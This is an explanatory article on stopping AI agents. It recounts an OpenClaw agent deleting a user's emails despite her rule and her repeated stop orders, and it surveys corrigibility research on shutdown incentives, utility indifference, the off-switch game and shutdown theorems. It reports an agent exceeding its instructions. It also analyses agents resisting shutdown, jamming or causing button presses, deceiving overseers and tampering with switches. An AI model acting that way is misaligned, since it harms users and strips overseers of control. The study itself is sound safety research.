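# Interruptibility of AI agents: cooperation with a stop and enforcement of it

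## Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Interruptibility is the property that lets people halt a machine or program while it is running. In most machinery it depends on brakes, switches and rules about who may use them. AI agents have made it a research subject of its own. An agent is an AI system that acts on outside systems with little human supervision. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their direct access to tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services, which lets them take actions that a chatbot could only describe. Unlike an escalator, an agent can also learn that someone wants it to stop, and this may affect what it does next.

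People can stop an agent by asking it to stop and relying on it to comply, or by having the system that runs it enforce the stop, whether or not the agent cooperates. In February 2026 a user tried both on the same agent, and only the second worked.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, connect to services such as e-mail, and direct by chat message. One user, Summer Yue, directs alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) collected on a weblog, Yue told the agent to check an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told to, but it began deleting e-mails anyway.

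Yue's screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 in the evening to describe what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". Between her messages, the agent kept running commands, one of them under a comment describing a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later wrote to the agent in an exchange that appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This stopped the agent, which had by then trashed or archived hundreds of messages.

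Yue's explanation is that the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything an agent reads during a job goes into that window alongside the user's words. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts it. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a summary replaces the older conversation and the recent messages stay unchanged. Yue had run the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. The real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which removed her rule because it was among the oldest text in the window.

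The agent gave a different account when Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, answering that it did and that it had violated it. That answer deserves little weight because Yue's question contained the rule, so the model could have produced the same confession whether or not the rule had been in its context during the deletions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* agrees with Yue's account and compares compaction to the lossy compression of a photograph, which loses detail with each pass.

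But compaction can explain only why the agent began deleting, not why the three orders to stop failed. Compaction leaves recent messages alone, and those orders were the most recent messages in the conversation. They most likely failed because of the software between Yue's phone and the model.

### Model, harness and substrate

"The agent deleted her mail" doesn't distinguish between several things. The *model* is the trained network. It only produces output and cannot delete an e-mail directly, but its output can include a request, in a fixed format, to run a tool with particular arguments. The *harness* is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool requests and holds its credentials, in this case the keys to Yue's mail account. The agent is the model and harness together. The *substrate* is everything outside the model that its actions depend on, including the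 harness, the operating system, the network, the credentials, the servers, the chips and the power.

In the loop that OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes, the model requests one or more tool calls and the harness runs the whole batch. After the turn ends, the harness appends any messages the user has sent in the meantime to the conversation, then calls the model again. A message that arrives during a batch therefore does not interrupt it. The mid-2026 version of OpenClaw does let a new message cancel tool calls still waiting in a sequence, but a call that is already running finishes, and a batch of parallel calls runs in full.

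In early 2026 the wait was probably longer. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's queue document from January that survives in an offshoot of the project, describes a default under which messages sent during a run wait until the run is over and then go to the model together. If Yue had left that default in place, the model received none of her orders while the deletions went on. Her settings aren't publicly known, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the fault was in the harness that held her orders back, and a model more disposed to obey them would not have stopped any sooner.

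OpenClaw did have a faster way to stop a run. The harness compared each incoming message with a list of stop words and, on a match, aborted the run without calling the model. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the list had contained only "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", besides the command "/stop". The message had to consist of only that word, and none of Yue's did. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that a bare "stop" would have worked. It probably would have, though the version she was running is not known either.

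The change added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and about a dozen variants to the list, but its tests still listed "do not do that" among the phrases that must *not* trigger an abort. By the release of version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) had added that phrase too, so all three of Yue's orders now trigger the mechanism they had apparently missed. The longer list is an improvement, but it is still a guess about what frightened people will type. It can still miss real emergencies, but making it too broad would stop a run whenever somebody used a listed phrase in passing, which is presumably why the developers still require the phrase to stand alone.

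Yue's original rule, "Don't action until I tell you to", was a sentence in the model's context. As far as her posts show, nothing in the harness enforced it. The harness held credentials that permitted deletion, and it executed the deletions that the model requested. If the credentials had permitted only reading, those commands would have failed even after the sentence was lost from the context.

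### Cooperative and enforced stops

A *cooperative stop* works only if the agent notices the request and complies. An *enforced stop* is one that the substrate carries out, whatever the model outputs. OpenClaw's chat window accepts both kinds, and they look almost alike. The single word "stop" goes to the harness, which ends the run. "Stop, you are deleting the wrong folder" goes to the model, which may not see it in time or may not act on it. The enforced stop also doesn't cover background processes that the agent has started. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a user who wants to end one should ask the agent to run the command that kills it, which makes that stop cooperative.

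Designers of operating systems faced the same choice decades ago. A processor core runs many programs by switching among them. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, can make a switch only while it is running on the core itself, so it first has to get the core back from the program using it. Under cooperative multitasking, it waits for the program to hand control back, which a well-written program does every so often by calling the kernel. Won, in *Mechanism Limieted Direct Execution*, gives early versions of the Macintosh system and the Xerox Alto as examples, and Reineke, in *Limited Direct Execution*, adds Windows 3.x and the Atari ST. Both name rebooting the machine as the remedy for a program that never hands control back, which can happen without malice if the program enters an infinite loop.

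The alternative is a timer interrupt. At startup, the kernel sets a hardware timer to fire every so many milliseconds. Each time it fires, the processor suspends the running program and jumps to kernel code, which decides what runs next. The program cannot prevent the interrupt and takes no part in the decision. Reineke notes that modern operating systems no longer rely on the cooperative method.

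Unix-like systems, including macOS, still have both kinds of stop for ending a program permanently. They use signals, which are short notices that the kernel delivers to a running program. The GNU C Library manual describes SIGTERM as the normal way to politely ask a program to terminate. The program can handle, block or ignore SIGTERM, but it can do none of these with SIGKILL, which is always fatal. If a program survives SIGKILL, the manual considers that an operating system bug that the user should report. The shell command "kill" sends SIGTERM by default, so it only requests that the program stop.

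A stop can be enforced against one layer of a system and still depend on another. When OpenClaw's harness aborts a run, it enforces the stop against the model. But the harness is itself a program, and a SIGTERM is a request that it can ignore. SIGKILL enforces the stop against the harness but depends on a working kernel, while cutting the power doesn't depend on software. Running to the Mac mini took Yue to a lower layer, where a stop didn't require the layer above to do anything. The moves available at each layer, or *interruption sites*, matter to anyone who wants a stop that an agent cannot refuse.

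### Immediate and orderly halts

SIGKILL always works, but the GNU manual recommends it only as a last resort, after milder signals such as SIGTERM have failed, because it gives programs no chance to tidy up before they end. Programs often need to do this, for example by saving their state, deleting temporary files or restoring terminal settings.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on industrial machinery, defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress. It overrides the machine's other functions. Once someone presses the button, the stop command stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not by itself restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protections, not a replacement for them.

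How the machine comes to rest is the subject of IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which distinguishes three categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the moving parts at once, and they come to rest however they may.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brings itself to rest under control, and removes it afterwards.
- **Category 2** also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

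An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. Removing power immediately is not always safer, or even quicker. A heavy spindle can coast for a long time without power, whereas a powered motor could brake it. Perez makes a related point about chemical process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

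The categories carry over to agents fairly well, as an analogy. Sending SIGKILL to the harness resembles category 0. Letting the harness finish or undo the current operation before killing it resembles category 1. Pausing an agent that keeps its processes and credentials resembles category 2, with the drawback that the agent still has everything it needs to resume. An orderly stop is meant to leave the system in a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerously half done. An agent that stops between the two halves of a payment, or midway through moving a database, has not reached a safe state. However, an orderly stop takes time, and if the agent does the cleanup itself, the stop depends on its cooperation during that time.

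Neither kind of halt can undo what an agent has already done. Most actions have a *commit point*, after which the tool that performed the action can no longer withdraw it. An e-mail reaches that point when it is sent. Moving a message to the trash can usually be reversed, since most mail services keep trashed messages for a while, and in that respect Yue's agent was doing one of the less destructive things that an agent with her credentials could have done. Killing the harness on one computer also does not cancel a request that another company's server has already accepted. Physical devices can behave in the same way. tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, from the documentation of a software library for small positioning motors, describes a stop command that skips the queue and reaches the motor at once, but a move to a fixed position still runs to its end once the library has sent it.

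### The stages of a stop

The motor's stop command arrives but doesn't halt the move. Yue's messages would very likely have halted the agent if they had arrived in the right form. These failures occur at different stages of a stop, which has six: detection, decision, delivery, enforcement, the effects already committed, and restart.

Detection went well in Yue's case partly because she happened to be reading the chat where the agent printed its commands. If the agent had been working overnight, probably nobody would have been reading. The decision to stop it was also easy. Yue owned the inbox and had set up the agent, so she needed nobody's permission, and she gave her first order about a minute after her first question. In a company, the person who notices the trouble may lack the authority to halt the system, and the person with that authority may want more evidence first.

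Her stop messages seem to have failed at delivery. They reached the harness but went no further, or at least not soon enough. She then enforced the stop at a lower layer by killing the processes, but by that time the agent had already affected hundreds of messages.

Restart gets less attention than the other stages. The agent was soon running again and reported that it had written Yue's rule into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That fixes the fault she had diagnosed, but the rule still works only if the model follows it, and writing it there gives the harness no new way to block a deletion. Software can also restart without a human decision, because many systems run a supervisor program that relaunches whatever has stopped. A factory machine that restarted by itself after an emergency stop would violate ISO 13850.

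People who work on stopping agents tend to focus on different stages, and they hold three main views. The first is that agents should be built to accept correction and shutdown, which is called *corrigibility*, because a capable agent without it will have reason to work around any switch. The second is that the system the agent runs on must be able to halt it whatever the model outputs, because nobody can be sure enough of an agent's disposition to rely on it. The third, which Perez defends, is that willing agents and working switches are not enough until people and institutions have the authority, evidence and legal duties they need to use them.

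## The case for agents that accept being switched off

Yue stopped her agent by killing its processes, and as far as anyone knows the agent did nothing to prevent it. The case for corrigibility concerns agents that would try to prevent a shutdown. Its supporters do not object to switches, sandboxes or power cables, but they argue that designers can foresee only some of the ways around a barrier, and that a more capable agent with a reason to get past it may find one they missed. They therefore think it is safer to build an agent that has no such reason.

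### Why most goals favour staying on

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a system that picks whichever action best serves its goal will tend to resist being switched off, whatever the goal, with few exceptions. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it can foresee that someone may turn it off and has a way to prevent this, it will. Nobody needs to program a survival instinct into it. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

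The argument establishes an incentive to stay on, but that incentive can be weak or absent. A system has no reason to resist being switched off if its goal is already complete, if it cannot affect its switch, or if resisting would set back its goal more than the extra running time would advance it. The argument also depends on the system choosing actions by their consequences for a goal, which may be a poor description of today's language models.

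Where the argument does apply, it is a strong reason not to rely on barriers. In the lecture, Omohundro considers keeping a system from rewriting itself by denying it access to its own code or by giving it a kind of revulsion against changing that code. He predicts that if rewriting serves the system's goal, the system will treat both barriers as "problems to solve" and may build a second agent to run the computations it can't run itself.

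### The 2015 requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues turned this worry into a research problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Part of their case against barriers is that people may not foresee how an agent would get around them. They cite a 2002 experiment that used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the evolved designs used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. They argue that a generally intelligent agent would find far more of these unforeseen solutions.

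Soares and colleagues also make an argument that would hold even if the barrier never failed. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers will look for ways to do it. They think it is a mistake to build a system to run a search that would harm its builders if it succeeded, whatever the odds. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. For the same reason, they reject penalties for deception or for blocking the switch. A penalty applies only to what its definition covers, so the agent has a reason to find ways of misleading people that the definition leaves out.

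They call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

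This requires much more than compliance. An agent that shuts down whenever asked, but talks its operators out of asking, fails the second requirement.

Soares and colleagues then study shutdown alone, mathematically. Their agent is an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and it takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Words like "prefers" are shorthand for that arithmetic. They want a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent must shut down when people press a button. It must have no reason to prevent a press, and no reason to cause one. It must have reason to build other agents only if they also shut down when the button is pressed. If the button has not been pressed, it must pursue its normal task.

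### Utility indifference

An agent can be given one utility function for normal work and another, which rewards shutting down, for use after people press a stop button. It is hard to set the relative values of the two so that the agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press. Suppose that the normal task is worth 10, that shutting down on request is worth 2, and that people will press the button with probability 0.5. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the agent can jam the button by giving up 1 unit of its normal task, jamming is worth 9, so it jams the button. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 15 and a certain press is worth 20, so the agent has reason to bring about a press, if necessary by behaving so badly that people want to stop it.

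Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only while the normal task is also worth 10. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from being shut down. The value of shutdown therefore has to adjust automatically as the agent acts and learns.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had described a correction that does this. In the 2015 version the agent takes a first action *a*, sees whether people have pressed the button, and acts again. Write U_N for the normal utility and U_S for the shutdown utility. The agent maximises

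- U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U_S + f(*a*), if somebody does,

where f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*], and E[…] stands for the agent's expected value under the conditions after the bar.

The first term of f adds the value the agent expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the value it expected from shutting down. After a press, the U_S terms cancel and the agent's expected value is E[U_N | no press, *a*], the same as it would have been without the press. Since both branches are worth the same, the agent will give up nothing to change their probabilities. In the example, f is 8, leaving the button alone is worth 10, and jamming it is worth 9. Once people have pressed the button, no later action can change f(*a*), so the agent does whatever scores highest on U_S, which is to shut down.

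Armstrong gives an example of how indifference to being destroyed would make a barrier more effective. A person stands ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. An ordinary AI that planned to do so would first have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. An indifferent AI would gain nothing from that step, so it would most likely skip it and leave the detonator working.

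The cancellation that makes the method work also causes its failures. It removes U_S from the agent's first choice, so the agent will give up nothing to make a later shutdown go well. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines halt on a shutdown command would hinder the normal task at all, even by using a little computing time, the agent won't do it, however dangerous the running machines would be. It also has no motive to make the agents it builds obedient too. Carey and Everitt (2023) add in *Human Control* that the agent may have no motive to preserve equipment used only for shutdown, or to make sure that people give it the right instruction.

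A stranger failure comes from the condition "no press" in the formula. The agent can raise its expected utility *given that nobody presses* by arranging for the button to be pressed in the bad cases. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But if it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected utility given no press is 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever the outcome is bad, so that people press the button.

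Later proposals fix some of this. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent plan both for a world where the shutdown request arrives and for one where it doesn't, while ignoring any effect its actions have on which one occurs. Because the agent now plans for how well it shuts down, it avoids building machines that ignore the command. However, Carey and Everitt point out that it still has no incentive to inform people properly before they decide whether to shut it down.

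Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that the subagent problem arises partly because the 2015 model places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Holtman puts the function inside the simulated world, which gives the agent a reason to protect it, including its shutdown provisions. Holtman proves that such an agent, with a new correction term, meets all five conditions in a large class of model worlds. In one simulation, an agent runs a car factory, and the public will eventually press a button to make it switch from petrol cars to electric ones. An agent without the correction term diverts capacity to lobbying for a later press, while one with the term never lobbies.

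The proof excludes hostile worlds. When an outsider offers the simulated agent free cars for deleting its correction term, it refuses four and accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it takes an offer of about 5,000 cars for the agent to accept. The agent is also so close to indifferent about the button that small incentives can change its behaviour. If disabling the button happens to raise production by 1 per cent, the agent will disable the button or press it. Holtman proposes building the hardware so that tampering uses up substantial resources.

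That remedy is a barrier, but a much less demanding one than Omohundro's chess robot would require. It only has to make tampering a net loss for an agent with little to gain from it. Combining a weak incentive to tamper with a barrier is the most defensible version of the corrigibility view, because the barrier no longer has to withstand everything the agent can do.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference compensates an agent for being stopped, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes an agent that benefits from the possibility of being stopped, because a person's decision to stop it carries information.

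The game has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is u. It aims to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know what u is. It has three choices:

- Acting at once, bypassing the human, is worth E[u].
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring means proposing the action and waiting. A human who knows u and never errs allows the action if u is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)].

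Whatever u is, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so deferring is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose the robot believes its action has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Deferring to the human, who would stop the action only if it were bad, is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. The difference of 1 is the expected loss that the human prevents. Even a confident robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, without a separate reward for doing so.

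The result depends on how well the human's choice tracks u. If the switch went off at random, deferring would never beat the better of acting and staying off. Suppose instead that the human is usually right but makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of u. Deferring is then worth 9.5(1 − e) − 1e, or 9.5 − 10.5e. This falls below 8.5, the value of bypassing the human, once e exceeds 1/10.5, or about 0.095. Of the 10.5, 9.5 comes from the human stopping good actions, so the robot's reason to override the human is mostly that they may be too quick to press the button.

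Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model an adult's errors as becoming rarer when more is at stake, unlike the fixed e above. But high stakes do not always prevent errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people also err because they can't process information fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading.

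A designer could try to strengthen deference by making the robot less sure of itself, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants makes worse proposals. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the loss from this excess uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge a limitation of their model, which treats the human's decision as the only source of information about u. If the robot could learn u some other way, it might do best to disable the switch, learn u, and then decide.

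### When the human or the agent's model is wrong

Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the robot's action is good, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad. Acting is worth G − L, and deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth G − e(G + L). If acting is better than staying off, the robot overrides the human once e exceeds the break-even error rate, L/(G + L). The surer the robot is that its action is good, the smaller L becomes and the fewer human errors it will tolerate.

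Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives an example in which even a low rate of human error makes it better for an agent not to ask. An assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob should book without asking.

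| What the robot believes about the action | Acting | Deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 at 95%, −20 at 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| +10 at 99%, −20 at 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| Anything from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| +10 for certain | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Alice's answers can mislead Rob, for example because he mishears her or because she is lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Neth doubts that designers could simply make Rob ignore these possibilities, because an agent that assumes people always reveal their true preferences would do badly at many real tasks.

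Neth also separates deferring from learning, which the original paper treats as nearly the same thing. Rob never loses by hearing Alice's answer first if he remains free to ignore it, but he gives up that freedom when he defers. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a Rob who listens and then chooses will book regardless of Alice's answer, which is worth 40, while deferring is worth about 39.7.

Neth also objects that some agents may not value learning. I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information never hurts applies to expected-utility maximisers that are certain they will update their beliefs by the exact rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible agent would allow for faults in its own reasoning. An agent with such doubts, or one that gives extra weight to the worst case, can sometimes do better by refusing free information. This objection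 matters less than the one about misleading answers, which requires only that a person is sometimes wrong.

There is a case for the robot going ahead when the human is probably mistaken. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others found in 2017 that, when people are imperfectly rational, an agent acting on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. Neth agrees that overriding the human is reasonable if the robot started with reasonable beliefs. But the game was attractive because designers would not need to get the robot's values exactly right, since it would defer anyway. If deference depends on the robot's prior (its beliefs before it has any evidence), they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with a badly chosen prior might not ask before carrying out a plan to halt climate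 change, even if the plan would turn the sky permanently orange.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already examined what happens when the robot's model contains an outright mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general scheme behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a machine learns a person's goals while serving them.) In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the −50 as +54. When that happens, the robot takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because it calculates that stopping would lose 54. This occurs in 5 per cent of cases and loses 2.5 on average across all cases, more than the human can gain in the others.

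Further learning does not correct such a robot, because the error is in how it uses what it learns to judge value. Soares and colleagues had anticipated this point in 2015 with the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

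Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders. This raises the human's expected result to +0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the order applies. A faulty robot that can avoid them will do so. A large reward for shutting down makes a healthy robot shut down too, so it never does any work. A reward just large enough to make the robot indifferent fails if avoiding those situations brings even a trivial gain, such as a chance to reuse the button's hardware. Carey concludes that a small module, simple enough to verify, should enforce shutdown and override everything else. The rest of the agent should cooperate, with no incentive to remove or damage the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the agent's reward function and prior are wrong.

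Newer versions of the game have the same difficulty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask. It does not need built-in uncertainty about what people want. It learns to ask because of the rewards it has received, so its deference is only as reliable as those rewards.

### Putting deference first

If deference that depends on the agent's other beliefs is fragile, designers could make deference a priority in its own right. They would then need to define it, and Carey and Everitt propose three conditions. *Obedience* means that the agent and any agents it has created shut down whenever the human asks. *Vigilance* means that the human asks whenever, given what they know, continuing is expected to be worse than stopping. *Caution* means that shutdown itself does no expected harm, which rules out an agent that escapes shutdown by making itself indispensable.

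Carey and Everitt prove that when all three conditions hold, the human can expect to be no worse off than at a neutral baseline. Vigilance depends partly on the agent, which must not mislead the person who holds the switch. The conditions still allow some manipulation. An agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, if the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human would let it continue. Their procedure for building such an agent also requires the human's true utility function, and they concede that designers who had it would have little need for a switch.

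Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids relying on that function for the agent's obedience. The agent has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human's approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding actions that close off future options;
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities, with weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart that gains on lower utilities can never outweigh a loss on a higher one. The first utility is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts without approval, so waiting gains 2α₁ on that term. Acting without approval could gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, caution and the task, where B is the largest possible size of the task utility. If α₁ is more than half that amount, the agent waits, however useful the action looks.

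Nayebi's agent would still defer where the robot in the off-switch game would not. In the earlier example with a human who errs one time in five, deferring is worth 7.4 and acting is worth 8.5, so the robot overrides the human. Nayebi states that the result holds for imperfectly rational humans, which is the closest thing to a reply to Neth, whose paper Nayebi does not discuss. However, this approach gives up the claim that the agent gains value by deferring. The agent asks permission before every action and sometimes loses value by doing so, and the good results that Nayebi promises still require a vigilant human.

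The guarantee is exact for a single decision by an agent with exactly these utilities, but real agents would have to learn the utilities from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure then grows in proportion to the error in the learned utilities, and infers that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning. But the theorem uses the *largest* error across all possible situations, whereas ordinary testing measures the average error over the situations tested. An agent that maximises a learned score will also tend to seek out situations where the score is wrong, much as Soares and colleagues expected an agent to look for gaps in a penalty.

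The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. The proof uses a discount factor γ, the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest possible size of the weighted sum. The margin for the fourth utility is at most α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives almost no weight to future rewards. Designers of agents for long tasks usually want γ close to 1. With γ below 1/9, the bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each additional step, so it soon exceeds 1 and becomes uninformative unless the errors are tiny. Nayebi has not yet provided a useful guarantee for the long tasks that people give to agents, though none of this shows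 that such an agent would misbehave.

Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the corrigibility rules. For any computer program, it is possible to build an agent that breaks one of the rules exactly when that program finishes running. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which is the halting problem and can't be solved by any algorithm. The limit matters most for agents that someone has tampered with, since their design could be anything. People can still prove things about a particular agent that they built to be checkable, and Nayebi shows that checking any agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

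### Asking for less, or for something else

In response to these difficulties, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, which the 2015 paper treated as a failure. If such an AI can reach its own off button, it will turn itself off and end the danger. The goal therefore acts as a tripwire, because an AI that works out how to escape human control will use the discovery to shut itself down. The standing objection is that an AI without access to the button might threaten or harm people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

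Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores the same idea and adds the worry that the AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds. The proposal turns Omohundro's argument to the designers' advantage, since the AI's drive to achieve its goal now favours shutdown. But a capable system would still have a strong reason to influence the people around it, which corrigibility was meant to remove.

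*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) narrows the demand instead. It asks only that, in specified circumstances, agents shut down on request and not try to prevent such requests. It sets aside the 2015 requirements about honesty and repairing safety measures. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, arguing that it may be good for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. This narrower demand is easier to satisfy, but someone has to specify the circumstances in advance, and an agent that meets the demand could still deceive people about other things.

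A more basic doubt is whether a very capable agent would stay corrigible at all. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that such an agent would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might do so because it values accepting them, but then designers must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its architecture might instead make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a barrier at that level of capability. The paper leaves open that a capable agent might conclude by its own reasoning that keeping human trust is worthwhile. That would be a fragile basis for control, since further reasoning could change the agent's conclusion. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about the prior question of what preferences an agent would need to leave its shutdown button alone and still be useful.

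## What the shutdown theorems prove, and the case against them

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) keeps the 2015 conditions for shutdown except the one about building other agents. The agent must still shut down when someone presses its button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The last of these requirements makes the problem hard, because a useless program can easily meet the other two. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that the traits that make an agent useful also give it reasons to interfere with the button. The theorems apply only to agents that can interfere. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no information about shutdown and no way to prevent it, so its preferences don't affect whether people can shut it down.

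The 2015 results cover agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's results cover a wider class, including agents whose preferences no utility function could represent. Here, "prefers" is shorthand for how an agent reliably chooses.

### Prevent, leave or cause

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose people will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Tampering takes no resources and changes nothing else. Afterwards the agent either shuts down or carries on.

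Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
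- If it ranks two outcomes equally, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Under the last two assumptions, the three actions lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities. The agent carries on with probability 0.9 if it prevents a press, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 if it causes a press. An agent that prefers to carry on will therefore prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will cause one. Even a slight preference is enough, because tampering has no drawback for the agent.

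The second theorem addresses how often an agent will have such a preference, which the first leaves open. It also assumes *completeness*, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. In Thornley's example, an agent finds between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two. Since it prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two, it must also prefer the long run with three to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, at most six are ties, so in at least 30 pairs the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

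In practice, tampering takes time and computing power, which might deter an agent. The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to tamper. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that staying on for a step without finding anything is worth no more to it than shutting down at once. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts and shutting down. If it can avert the shutdown by spending the resources that would have found those 50 facts, it will. A more patient agent would give up more. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers shutting down to carrying on would spend resources to get the shutdown button pressed.

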